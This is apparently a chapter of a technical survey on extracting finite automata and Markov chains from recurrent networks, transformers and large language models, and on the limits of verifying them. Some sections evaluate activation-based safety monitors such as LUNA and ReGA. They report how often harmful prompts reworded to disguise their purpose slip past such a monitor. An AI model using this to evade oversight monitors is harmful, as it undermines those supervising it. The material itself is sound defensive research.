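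These systems avoid the state explosion of the early grid methods by reducing the number of dimensions. *DeepCruiser* (2018), a forerunner of DeepStellar, keeps only the few directions in which the recorded hidden states vary most. Three directions with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, whether the network has eight hidden units or 500. DeepCruiser discards differences in all the other directions, even if the network depends on them.

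Dong and colleagues group the hidden states with k-means and record the sequence of clusters the network passes through for each training text. They arrange these sequences in a tree and count how often each branch occurs. If 80 sequences start with cluster a, and 50 of them continue with a and 30 with b, the next cluster is a with probability 0.625 and b with probability 0.375. The program then merges nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for everything that follows. It adds clusters until the model reaches the fidelity the user asked for.

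To classify a text, the program follows the network's sequence of clusters to a state of the model. It then uses probabilistic model checking to compute the chance of reaching each label from that state. For one film review, the probabilities were 0.85 for "positive" and 0.15 for "negative".

On two sets of film reviews, the model of Dong and colleagues averaged 89% and 96% fidelity. A k-means automaton that keeps only the most frequent transitions reached 64% and 62%, and the method of Weiss and colleagues ran out of time on vocabularies of more than 20,000 words. The comparison is uneven because the model of Dong and colleagues takes the network's hidden states as input, not the text. The network has to process the whole review first, and its last hidden state already determines its answer. The model therefore cannot predict what the network would do with a text it has not read, but it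 can help to explain or monitor a running network, and Dong and colleagues used it to detect adversarial texts.

The probabilities also come from a different source than those in a text generator. These classifiers are deterministic, so a probability of 0.85 reflects how often similar paths in the training data led to a given label. A different mix of reviews would change the chain's probabilities even if the network stayed the same.

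### Deploying the extracted controller

All of these methods leave a gap between the model and the network. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) remove this gap by using the extracted model in place of the network.

Their networks choose actions for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment, such as a robot with limited sensors. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and what the agent observes in each state. Because several states can look the same, the agent may need to remember what it has seen and done. A recurrent network keeps this memory in its hidden state.

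The procedure starts from a trained network and a requirement, for example that the agent reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9.

1. **Make the memory finite.** Insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers, each of which can only be −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^B memory states, or 27 for B = 3.
2. **Extract a controller.** Run the modified network in the simulated environment and record how its memory state changes after each action and observation. The resulting table, together with the probability of each action, is a finite-state controller.
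3. **Check it.** Combine the controller with the POMDP. The controller fixes the probabilities of all actions, so the result is an ordinary Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the probability of reaching the goal.
4. **Improve it.** If the requirement fails, either allow more memory states or train the network further on situations taken from the failures, and start again.

A controller with too little memory can fail however well it is trained. In one example, three states look identical to the agent. A controller with a single memory state has to use the same probabilities for "up" and "down" in all three. With two memory states, it can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

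Carr and colleagues choose between more memory and more training based on how random the controller's actions are in the critical states. The introduction of their paper prescribes more training when the actions are very random, but a later passage prescribes more memory, so anyone reproducing the method should test the rule both ways. The paper reports that the whole procedure scales up to a thousand times better than established POMDP solvers and comes within 2% of the best known values. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the same loop of extracting, verifying and improving as a general way to obtain safe controllers from learned ones.

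The agent uses the controller produced by this procedure instead of the network. The model checker therefore examines the same controller that will choose the actions, so its verdict needs no ε or δ for a mismatch with the network. A controller that imitates the network poorly may perform worse, but the verdict is still valid. Kolen exempted this case from the objection to extraction.

The verdict still depends on the POMDP, so the computed probability may be wrong if the real environment moves the robot differently. The network also remains unverified, so an engineer who put it back because it performed better would lose the guarantee.

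## Choosing what counts as a state in a transformer

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no fixed-size vector that it updates with each token. The software that runs it caches the vectors from all earlier positions, but the cache grows with every token. It therefore never returns to an earlier value, and its values cannot form a finite set of states.

L* can run on a transformer's answers alone, as the TAYSIR competition showed, but its equivalence queries can then be answered only by testing strings. Using the network's internal states to answer them, as Weiss and colleagues did for recurrent networks, requires deciding what counts as a state in a transformer and how to define the transitions between states.

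### The whole context as the state

The only exact choice of state is the whole text that the network can see. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) models a language model this way, assuming a finite vocabulary and a context window of K tokens, the most the network can read at once. Each text that fits in the window is a state. Each step appends a token with the probability that the network gives it, and drops the oldest token if the window is full. The result is a finite Markov chain, equivalent to an n-gram model with n = K + 1 and probabilities from the network instead of from counts.

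Zekri and colleagues built the whole chain for a tiny model with two tokens and a window of three. The chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and they filled in the transitions by prompting the model with all 14 strings. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10^4,814 states. Even a window of two tokens would give 2.5 billion. A model checker can therefore handle only a small part of this chain, such as the tree of likely continuations of one prompt.

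The exact chain still shows that a useful property needs a horizon or a token that ends the reply. The chain has no end state and gives every token a positive probability at every step, so with probability 1 it eventually produces every sequence that fits in the window. The query `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` would therefore return 1 for any network if the unsafe text fits in the window. The property also needs a fixed sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. In Zekri and colleagues' tiny model, the starting text stopped affecting the output after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At 0.2, it still had an effect after a million steps.

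### A recurrent network as a stand-in

A smaller model requires merging prefixes. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extract a DFA from the recurrent network. They use BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string and classifies it from the final vector at a special token placed in front of the string. The recurrent network reuses BERT's output layer, and it learns to give the same classifications and to end each string with a hidden state close to that vector. The algorithm of Weiss and colleagues can then run on it unchanged.

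Matching the vectors as well as the accept-or-reject outputs raised the DFA's agreement with the transformer from 51% to 76% of strings on the sixth Tomita grammar.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 regular languages. On eight, the transformer, the recurrent network and the DFA all agreed on every string. On five others, the transformer was right only about half the time, and four of the five DFAs agreed with it on 69% to 76% of strings. The fifth DFA was for Parity, which is discussed below. For some of the harder languages, the DFA had about 30 states. One of these languages was binary numbers divisible by three, which a DFA with three states can recognise. Zhang and colleagues take the size of these DFAs as evidence that the transformer memorises long patterns instead of learning the rule.

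That conclusion needs to be checked on the transformer itself. L* queried the recurrent network, so the extra states prove that the recurrent network is irregular. They could come from the transformer or from the recurrent network's poor imitation of it.

### The vector just before the output layer

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the intermediary is unnecessary. They use the transformer's activations just before the output layer as the state. To find a transition, they append a symbol to the prefix, rerun the transformer, and read the new activations. Membership queries also go to the transformer, so every counterexample is a real disagreement with it.

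A transformer's final vector determines its current answer but not its future answers. For example, a transformer that accepts the strings whose number of a's is a multiple of three could give a and aa exactly the same final vector, since it rejects both and the output layer uses the vector only to accept or reject the current string. But if one more a is added to each, the transformer rejects the first string, now aa, and accepts the second, now aaa. In a recurrent network, two prefixes with the same hidden state always get the same answer when the same symbols are added to both.

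Adriaensen and Maene's main experiment largely avoids the problem through its training task. The transformer had to output the current state of the target automaton after every symbol, so its final vector had to differ between states. The extracted model is a Moore machine whose labels are the state names. This also makes extraction easy for L*, because the label alone distinguishes any two states.

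Few networks in use have had such help. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on records of Python sessions with 64 commands that rearranged variables. The less often the records showed the variables' values, the worse the model tracked them.

The experiment used single-layer transformers with vectors of 16 numbers. It covered seven languages over 0 and 1, with three training runs for each. The training strings had 32 symbols, the test strings had 100, and each extraction had a 30-second time limit. The table gives averages over the last ten positions of the test strings.

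| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Target machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| strings that start with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| strings of 1s only | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| position on a row of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| position on a row of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| balanced brackets, one level | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
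| balanced brackets, two levels | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity (an odd number of 1s) | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

The extraction returned the target machine in 19 of the 21 runs, but a machine that recognizes the intended language can still be an unfaithful model of the transformer. With two levels of brackets, for example, the machines agreed with the transformers at the end of every string, but the first disagreement came after 45 symbols on average.

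### Parity

On Parity, the extracted machines predicted the transformer's late outputs no better than chance, yet two of the three were exactly the correct two-state machine.

In those two runs the search ended within a quarter of a second. It tries short strings first and stops once every new vector falls into a known cell. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the search apparently finished before reaching strings that long. A model checker could then prove that the extracted machine computes parity for strings of every length, even though the transformer fails on strings shorter than those it was trained on.

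The third run hit the time limit and returned a large machine, which was more faithful to its transformer than the simpler machines from the other runs were to theirs. The averages imply that it matched its transformer about 11 percentage points more often than the correct machine would have.

For Parity, Zhang and colleagues report that their DFA agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, but that the recurrent network from which they extracted it agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. The DFA must therefore disagree with the recurrent network on at least 49.7% of strings, so it cannot be a good copy of that network. The transformer was right on 50.1% of a balanced set, about what a network would score by giving every string the same answer. A one-state DFA would match a network like that almost perfectly. But a recurrent network should also have learned to copy such a transformer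 easily, so one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the 99.6% agreement is not evidence that the method extracted the rule for Parity from a transformer.

### Training on valid strings only

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they see few examples of what follows an invalid beginning. Adriaensen and Maene imitated this by training transformers only on strings in the language. A DFA usually has a garbage state for prefixes that no continuation can make valid, such as any prefix with a 0 when the language allows only 1s. Valid strings never reach that state, and the transformers did not learn it.

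For the languages "only 1s" and "starts with 1", all six extractions returned the target automaton without its garbage state. These machines matched the transformers perfectly at late positions, although the transformers were right 0% and 42% of the time, respectively. The extraction had therefore worked, and the missing state showed what was wrong with the training. The results table lists the target as the output of two of the three runs for one level of brackets. That must be an error, because the same table reports 0% accuracy for the transformers and 100% agreement between them and the machines.

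Sequence accuracy, a common score, would have hidden the problem. In character prediction, the transformer predicts after each prefix which symbols may come next. Sequence accuracy counts a string as accepted only if the transformer predicted every symbol in it to be valid and also allowed the string to end. After one invalid symbol, the string counts as rejected whatever the transformer predicts afterwards, so a transformer can score 100% without a garbage state. Adriaensen and Maene point out that the machine for a row of two squares, with suitable labels, gets a perfect score on one level of brackets. This machine ignores illegal brackets, staying in the same state when it reads one.

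This matters for verification because users can type invalid text. A property such as "after a malformed command, the system issues no further commands" is about exactly the prefixes the score leaves out.

### Shortcuts in place of states

Theory explains much of this pattern. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) study a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other position, always on a given side, and has no other information about its own position. These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, but without unlimited repetition. The strings without 000 form a star-free language because they are the complement of "anything, then 000, then anything". In the smallest DFA for a star-free language,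 repeating a string never cycles through several states. Parity is not star-free because each 1 switches its smallest DFA between two states.

Such a transformer does not follow the DFA step by step. To check brackets nested at most two deep, it first marks every adjacent pair as matched. For each remaining bracket, it then looks at the nearest other unmatched bracket on the side where the partner should be. The string is balanced if this gives every remaining bracket a partner. The transformer never computes how many brackets are open, which is what the DFA's states record.

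Zhang and colleagues' transformers did no better than chance on five languages. All five require counting modulo some number, and none is star-free. Their transformers did learn the language of even-length strings of a's, which is not star-free either. But membership in that language depends only on the string's length, and BERT receives each token's position. Yang and colleagues prove that position information lets their transformers recognise more languages, but not Parity.

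Ordinary transformers spread their attention over many positions, and some hand-built ones can compute parity. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how a shallow transformer can simulate any DFA up to a chosen length. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states. The first layer combines the functions of neighbouring symbols, and each later layer combines the results in pairs, doubling the length covered. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an exact version in which r + 2 layers handle every string of up to 2^r − 1 symbols, so 12 layers are enough for 1,023 symbols with any DFA.

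A transformer can compute parity by an even shorter route. Attention counts the 1s, and the rest of the layer works out whether the count is odd. But the network has to learn which counts are odd, and it can go wrong on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on each. Accuracy fell when they changed the share of 1s in the parity strings and dropped sharply on longer strings, while an LSTM stayed perfect in both tests.

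If a transformer determines parity by counting, its activations represent the count rather than "even" or "odd". Clustering those activations may produce a new state for every count.

When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to write down the intermediate states as it went and to attend mainly to recent tokens, it no longer failed on longer strings. The state is then visible in the text, so an extraction method could read it from the last few tokens.

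### How much state tracking current models manage

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four tiers by how a program may change its variables.

| Tier | Allowed change | Transformers trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set a variable once | learned it, but failed on much longer inputs |
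| 2 (star-free) | overwrite it with a new value | learned it, but failed on much longer inputs |
| 3 (includes Parity) | update it from its own value, as in x = x + 5 | failed on much longer inputs |
| 4 | swap two variables | did not fully learn it even at training length |

The transformers had 275 million parameters and trained on inputs of up to 256 changes. Those without position encodings got worse as soon as inputs were longer than that. Those with a common encoding did not get worse until about ten times that length. Networks with a modern recurrent layer were perfect on the first three tiers for inputs of up to 64,000 changes.

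Four commercial models from autumn 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on the first two tiers but fell to chance on the other two once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Only the fourth tier is out of reach in principle. If a standard conjecture about shallow circuits, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve that tier's hardest tasks at every length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game and chess in some notations as examples. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that this argument does not apply to the lower tiers, so failures on the third must have other causes. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers often succeed anyway because they can reread the whole input and look up what they need instead of tracking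 it. This helps performance but leaves no compact state to extract.

### Whether transformers merge the right prefixes

If the true automaton is known, one can test whether a transformer tracks the automaton's states by looking only at the transformer's outputs. Vafa and colleagues devised two tests for this. In the compression test, they take two prefixes that lead to the same state and check whether the transformer allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they take two prefixes that lead to different states and check whether the transformer allows the continuations that are valid after one prefix but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability above 0.01.

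"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" studies transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections. The correct automaton needs a state for each combination of current position and destination, about 21 million states. Nearly every turn the transformers proposed was legal, and a simple classifier could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. Yet a transformer trained on shortest routes passed the compression test, which checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after different routes to the same state, for only 10% of states. One trained on random walks passed for 50%, although it was almost perfect at distinction, which means telling apart the continuations allowed from different states.

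A faithful model of the random-walk transformer must therefore have more states than the street map, because the transformer distinguishes many prefixes that the map would merge. An extraction that returned the correct map would be wrong about this network. Differences from the map can also affect the routes a transformer produces. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route transformer's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, while the random-walk transformer's stayed at 99%.

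They found a similar contrast in Othello, where a transformer trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly. Language models from 2024 also failed to merge equivalent prefixes in small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best score was 0.53, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%.

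### Clusters of activations

The opposite approach is to look for states in the activations and check them against a known process. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states and six visible symbols. He sorted the activations into four clusters with k-means and estimated the transition probabilities between clusters. All the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, so poor training cannot explain any failure to find the states.

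The clusters worked better the more the symbols revealed about the state. The table shows the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the estimated and true transition probabilities, which is zero when they are identical.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
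| hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, an untrained network did almost as well as a trained one, so the good match is no evidence that the transformer had learned the states. In the hardest case, the clusters were no better than shuffled ones. Even the best possible predictor picks the right hidden state only 38% of the time in that case, compared with 56% in the easiest. It keeps a probability for each of the four states and updates them with every symbol, and these gradual changes need not form four clusters.

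X also tested whether the clusters mattered to the network's behaviour by replacing an activation with one from another sequence. When symbols clearly revealed the state, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. This tests a proposed state more directly than checking whether the transition matrix looks right. But the test measured only the output at that position, so two activations could produce similar outputs there and still lead to different behaviour later.

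### When to expect a small automaton

Even when a transformer behaves like a finite automaton, that automaton may be very large. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that every simplified transformer whose attention heads each attend to a single position has an equivalent DFA, but that the DFA's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Such a transformer can count up to 2^(2^N) with a description of length polynomial in N. For some languages that these transformers recognize, even the smallest equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger than the transformer, so a recurrent network used in its place may also have to be huge. Checking whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, so an exact check is impractical in the worst case.

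Nested structure can also make the equivalent automaton very large, even without contrived counting. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) studies grammars with a limited number of nesting levels. Transformers can process these grammars one level per stage, but the equivalent automata grow exponentially with the number of levels.

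A small faithful automaton is a realistic hope for a transformer whose narrow task needs only a few states and no counting modulo a number. The training data should have shown the state often, or recent symbols should reveal it, and the data should have included invalid prefixes if users can produce them. Even then, the automaton can be trusted only up to the lengths at which someone has compared it with the transformer. A general chatbot meets hardly any of these conditions.

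Under any definition of state, we can test whether the extracted model was right to put two prefixes in the same state by adding the same continuation to both and comparing the transformer's predictions, and we can repeat this for a sample of such pairs. The continuations should be as long as the length over which the property must hold, because on Parity a machine that was right for the first 17 symbols was useless at 100.

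## Extracting finite models from large language models

Researchers have built finite models of language models with billions of parameters in two ways. Some cluster the activations and count how often the language model moves from one cluster to another. This works on ordinary text, but the finite model doesn't record the words. Others restrict the language model to a small alphabet, such as the characters of a number, and learn an automaton by querying which strings the language model can generate. This automaton describes the output itself, but the method has so far been used only for very short strings.

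### Clustering activations

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Markov abstractions of recurrent networks to language models in order to detect abnormal behaviour, such as false answers. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the language model on a set of texts and record the output of every layer at every token. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 131,072 numbers per token.
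2. Reduce these numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Divide the reduced space into states. A grid uses 3, 5 or 10 directions with 5, 10 or 15 intervals each. K-means and Gaussian mixtures (overlapping bell-shaped clusters) use 512 to 2,048 directions and 200, 400 or 600 clusters.
4. Count the transitions between states to get a Markov chain. Alternatively, fit a hidden Markov model, which treats the states from step 3 as noisy signs of further, unobserved states.
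5. Give each state a score, such as the average truthfulness of the answers that pass through it. To detect unusual or manipulated inputs, use the transition probabilities as scores instead.

A text's score is the average along its path. In one example, the language model answered that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scored 0.04, and the program flagged it as abnormal. The path reached a state with a score of 0.01 at the word "denser".

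Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on three language models: Alpaca and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and CodeLlama with 13 billion. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random abnormal text as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the table, a setting "separates" normal from abnormal texts if their transition probabilities differ significantly. Where two values appear, they are for Alpaca and Llama 2.

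| Task | Settings that separate the texts | Mean AUC of those settings | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences rewritten in an unusual style | 51%, 50% | 0.55, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Inputs altered to fool the model | 51%, 51% | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.83, 0.80 |
| False answers to general questions | 20%, 33% | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Faulty code, HumanEval problems | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty code, MBPP problems | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
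| Wrong code summaries, CodeSearchNet | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wrong code summaries, TL-CodeSum | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The means exclude every setting that failed to separate the texts, so an arbitrary setting would probably do worse. The best values are also biased upward, because they are the highest of many scores. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and luck can raise the best of a hundred or so scores on a set that small.

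Plain Markov chains took the top five places on every task, ahead of all the hidden Markov models. Some of the best grids were very large. The one that reached 0.83 on altered inputs had more than ten billion cells, while the data set had 11,484 texts. Even at a thousand tokens per text, the data could reach at most about 0.1% of the cells. A chain like this mostly records whether a transition has occurred before, which can expose an unusual input but merges few of the model's internal states.

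### Why detection gives no bound

An AUC stays the same whether one answer in two is false or one in a million, so it cannot show whether a language model meets a requirement such as "at most 0.01" on how often it answers falsely.

PRISM could still compute the chain's probability of reaching a low-scoring state. But as with the Markov abstractions of recurrent networks, the result would depend on the mix of texts that supplied the counts, and the chain could not predict an answer without running the language model. The result would also depend on merged states, each of which averages over different histories.

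Song and colleagues assess their chains with twelve quality measures, including the share of states that appear only in test texts, the effect of small disturbances, and how precisely the scores match the true ones. The last of these correlates strongly with the AUC on every task (between 0.81 and 1.00), as expected, since the detector works by averaging those scores. None of the twelve compares the text that the chain would predict with the text that the language model writes, so the procedure does not test the chain's fidelity to the model, on which any verdict about the model would depend.

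The measures also don't test whether the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds Markov chains from the recorded steps of AI agents, and requires this test, a test of fit and an analysis of uncertainty before anyone relies on the chain. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, the small transformers learned from a known process, so the clusters could be named using its true states, but nobody has a list of true states for a chatbot.

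### Fewer states for a narrower question

In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) argue that LUNA needs so many states because it is meant to represent everything in the activations. They keep only what helps to separate harmful texts from safe ones. Their program records the middle layer's activations on 640 safe and harmful texts, reduces them to eight directions, and sorts them into 32 clusters with k-means. Each cluster is a state, scored by the share of safe texts in it. To judge a new text, the program adds the scores of the last three states and the probabilities of the two transitions between them.

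On six language models with about 7 billion parameters, the average AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations. The test texts came from the same two collections as the training texts. On other collections, the program caught 87% of harmful texts and let 97% of ordinary ones through. It caught only 35% of prompts reworded to disguise their purpose, and 14% in the hardest set.

Wei and colleagues also tested a general-purpose chain in the style of LUNA. On a standard set of harmful prompts, it caught 21% or 2%, depending on the threshold, while their own program caught 81% or 74%. Their narrower chain is clearly the better detector, and its transitions contribute to detection, since removing them lowers the AUC for prompts to 0.920.

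The extracted chain describes how the language model's activations change while it reads other people's text, and does not predict what the language model will do. The prompts and replies used to build the chain came from existing data sets, and the program counts transitions only in safe texts so that anything unusual stands out. In one example, a request for a hacking script moves from a safe state to a harmful one along a transition with probability 0.01. This is how often the activations make that move from the safe state on safe texts, not the chance that the language model will write something harmful.

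Chains built from an agent's visible actions avoid this last problem. In *ProbGuard* (2025), human experts supply the states. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort actions and results into categories, then learned a Markov chain from 20 runs per task. Such a chain describes behaviour, but 20 runs is a small sample. An event that happens in one run in ten has a 12% chance of appearing in none of them.

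### Restricting the language model to numbers

The alternative is to make the output simple enough for an automaton. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, a group in Uruguay first restricted GPT-2 to digits after an initial "0." and learned a PDFA within a 30-second limit. They then drew 10,000 numbers from each model, and statistical tests found no difference between the samples. With samples of this size, such tests can miss a gap of one or two percentage points. When the group allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the PDFA still matched on the first digit, but finer tests showed clear differences.

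The same study showed that GPT-2's predictions can depend on whether the software puts a space before each word, which changes how the word is split into tokens. When GPT-2 completed "The man was trained in" with a profession, its two most likely choices were medicine and engineering with the space, and art and mathematics without it.

Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, study which strings a language model can produce at all, rather than how probable each string is. This depends on the decoding settings. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give every other token probability zero. Temperature alone makes no token impossible, but a low temperature concentrates the probability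 on a few tokens, so nucleus sampling removes more of the others.

These cuts can leave the language model with no tokens to choose from. In one example, GPT-2 had to produce a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the software kept the 200 most likely tokens and then removed any that did not fit the format. In 43% of runs, no token was left. The other runs could produce only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Iturbide and colleagues give a procedure that backs out of such dead ends and tries again. The procedure does not change which strings are possible, but it changes their probabilities, so a finite model extracted without it would give the wrong probabilities for a system that uses it.

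The main experiment used four open models from the Qwen3 family, two with 4 billion parameters and two with 30 billion. The prompt asked for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. The alphabet consisted of 13 characters, namely the ten digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and the letter e. A nine-state DFA called Number described the permitted format, which includes strings such as 21.76 and 2.176e1.

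1. To answer a membership query, the program runs the language model on the prompt followed by the string. The answer is yes if every character survives the top-k and nucleus cuts, the end marker survives them after the last character, and the string fits the format.
2. L* builds a hypothesis from these answers.
3. A PAC test compares the hypothesis with the language model. Half of the test strings are random sequences of the 13 characters and half are valid numbers. With random sequences alone, the learner found nothing meaningful, because few of them are numbers.
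4. The program stops if the hypothesis exceeds nine states or the run reaches 500 seconds. This limit makes it a bounded L*.

### Wrong automata that passed the test

In the first experiment, Iturbide and colleagues set the temperature and p to 1, so that only top-k removed tokens. They varied k from 20 to the whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and set ε and δ to 0.001.

For small k, the hypotheses usually exceeded the limit. L* never builds a hypothesis with more states than the smallest correct automaton, so in these cases the set of strings the language model could produce could not have matched the Number format exactly. In nine runs with large k or no cut, a hypothesis with seven or eight states passed the PAC test. All nine automata were wrong, because they accepted strings that are not numbers.

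In the Number format, a minus sign or a digit may follow "1e", but only a digit may follow "1e-". An automaton that merges these two situations has eight states and wrongly accepts "1e--5". Only about one in 3,700 random five-character strings has this form, and the other half of the test consists of valid numbers, which never expose the mistake. The PAC guarantee still holds because it allows disagreement on 0.1% of the test distribution.

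For one of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B-2507, Iturbide and colleagues repeated the run on the whole vocabulary with ε and δ at 0.0001. The first test then needs about 13 times as many strings, according to the PAC formula. The learner returned the correct nine-state automaton after 419 seconds, whereas the earlier run had returned a wrong one after 40 seconds. The researchers did not use the stricter setting elsewhere because of the time it would take.

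However, the correct automaton provides no information about Qwen3. Without a cut, a language model gives every token some positive probability, so it can produce every number in the format, and the right answer is the Number DFA whatever the model has learned. The run tested the learning procedure on a problem with a known solution, and comparison with that solution also showed that the other automata were wrong.

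Comparing the hypothesis with the Number DFA would have caught these errors more efficiently. By definition, every string the language model permits fits the Number format, so any string that the hypothesis accepts and Number rejects is a counterexample. Comparing two small DFAs is exact and fast, and needs no queries to the language model. A PAC test would then be needed only for mistakes within the format.

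### The empty language

Qwen3's recommended settings are a temperature of 0.7, p = 0.8 and k = 20. Iturbide and colleagues applied the recommended temperature and p to one of the larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, and again varied k. Every run finished in about 105 seconds, passed the PAC test, and returned an automaton that accepts no strings.

The language model could in fact produce some numbers, but fewer than 100 different ones, and none of them came up in the test. For example, the model can produce 6.28e-1, which a random sequence of seven characters matches about once in 63 million tries. Few strings counted as complete, because the end marker usually had a small probability and the low temperature and nucleus cut often eliminated it.

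This result is dangerous for verification. A checker would report that the empty automaton satisfies every requirement of the form "no output does X", and the report would come with a valid PAC guarantee at ε = 0.001. But the guarantee covers the strings in the test, nearly all of which the language model never generates. If the test set had been drawn from the language model's own output, the first complete number in it would have refuted the empty automaton.

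### Learning prefixes instead

Iturbide and colleagues repaired the method by asking which prefixes of numbers the language model can write, instead of which complete numbers. The end marker then no longer matters. Every prefix of a possible output also counts, including short ones such as "6" and "6.", which random tests find easily.

With the recommended temperature and p, the learner now returned non-empty automata. Three of the four models gave automata with four states, and Qwen3-4B usually gave one with seven. Changing k made almost no difference, because the temperature and the nucleus cut had already removed nearly all the candidate tokens. For comparison, the authors generated 3,000 numbers.

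| Model | Beginning in the automaton | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 or 1.2 | 0.345… and 1.234… |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 1.2 | always 1.23e-1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 | 6.23…, 6.28… and 6.32… |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 6.2 | always 6.28e-1 |

The automata showed that, under the recommended settings, answers to a request for any number between 0 and 1 began in only one or two ways. The automata match the most common outputs for the first few characters at best, though Iturbide and colleagues call them consistent with those outputs. For example, the automaton for Qwen3-30B-A3B rules out a 3 after "6.", but 6.32… was among that model's common outputs.

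Four states are also too few for the models that always wrote the same number. The string 6.28e-1 has seven characters, so a DFA for its prefixes needs eight accepting states, one for each length from zero to seven, and a garbage state for everything else. The learned automaton passed the PAC test because longer prefixes are rare in random tests, just as whole numbers were before.

The missing characters determine whether the output obeys the prompt. The two larger models have the same automaton, but 6.28e-1 lies between 0 and 1, while a number that begins with 6.28 lies in that range only if a negative exponent follows. This automaton therefore can't be used to check whether the output is in range.

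Iturbide and colleagues also learned prefixes with temperature and p set to 1. On the whole vocabulary, all four models yielded eight-state automata that passed the test. An exact comparison showed that none matched the prefixes of the Number format, which are again the correct answer when no tokens are cut. The eight-state limit may have ruled that answer out, because the automaton for those prefixes has eight states without a garbage state and nine with one.

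### How far these models are from ordinary text

The largest automaton that Iturbide and colleagues confirmed as correct has nine states over 13 characters, and the outputs they studied were often only seven characters long. Qwen3 chooses each token from about 150,000, and its replies can run to thousands of tokens. L* would need at least 1.35 million queries to fill a nine-state table over that vocabulary, and an automaton for a language model that writes prose would need far more than nine states.

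Shrinking the alphabet to an agent's actions helps keep the automata small. Those in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) have 10 to 43 states. Without merging states, they would have 382 to 63,897, most of which occur in too few recorded runs to estimate their probabilities reliably. But these automata describe the order of an agent's actions and leave out the text it writes.

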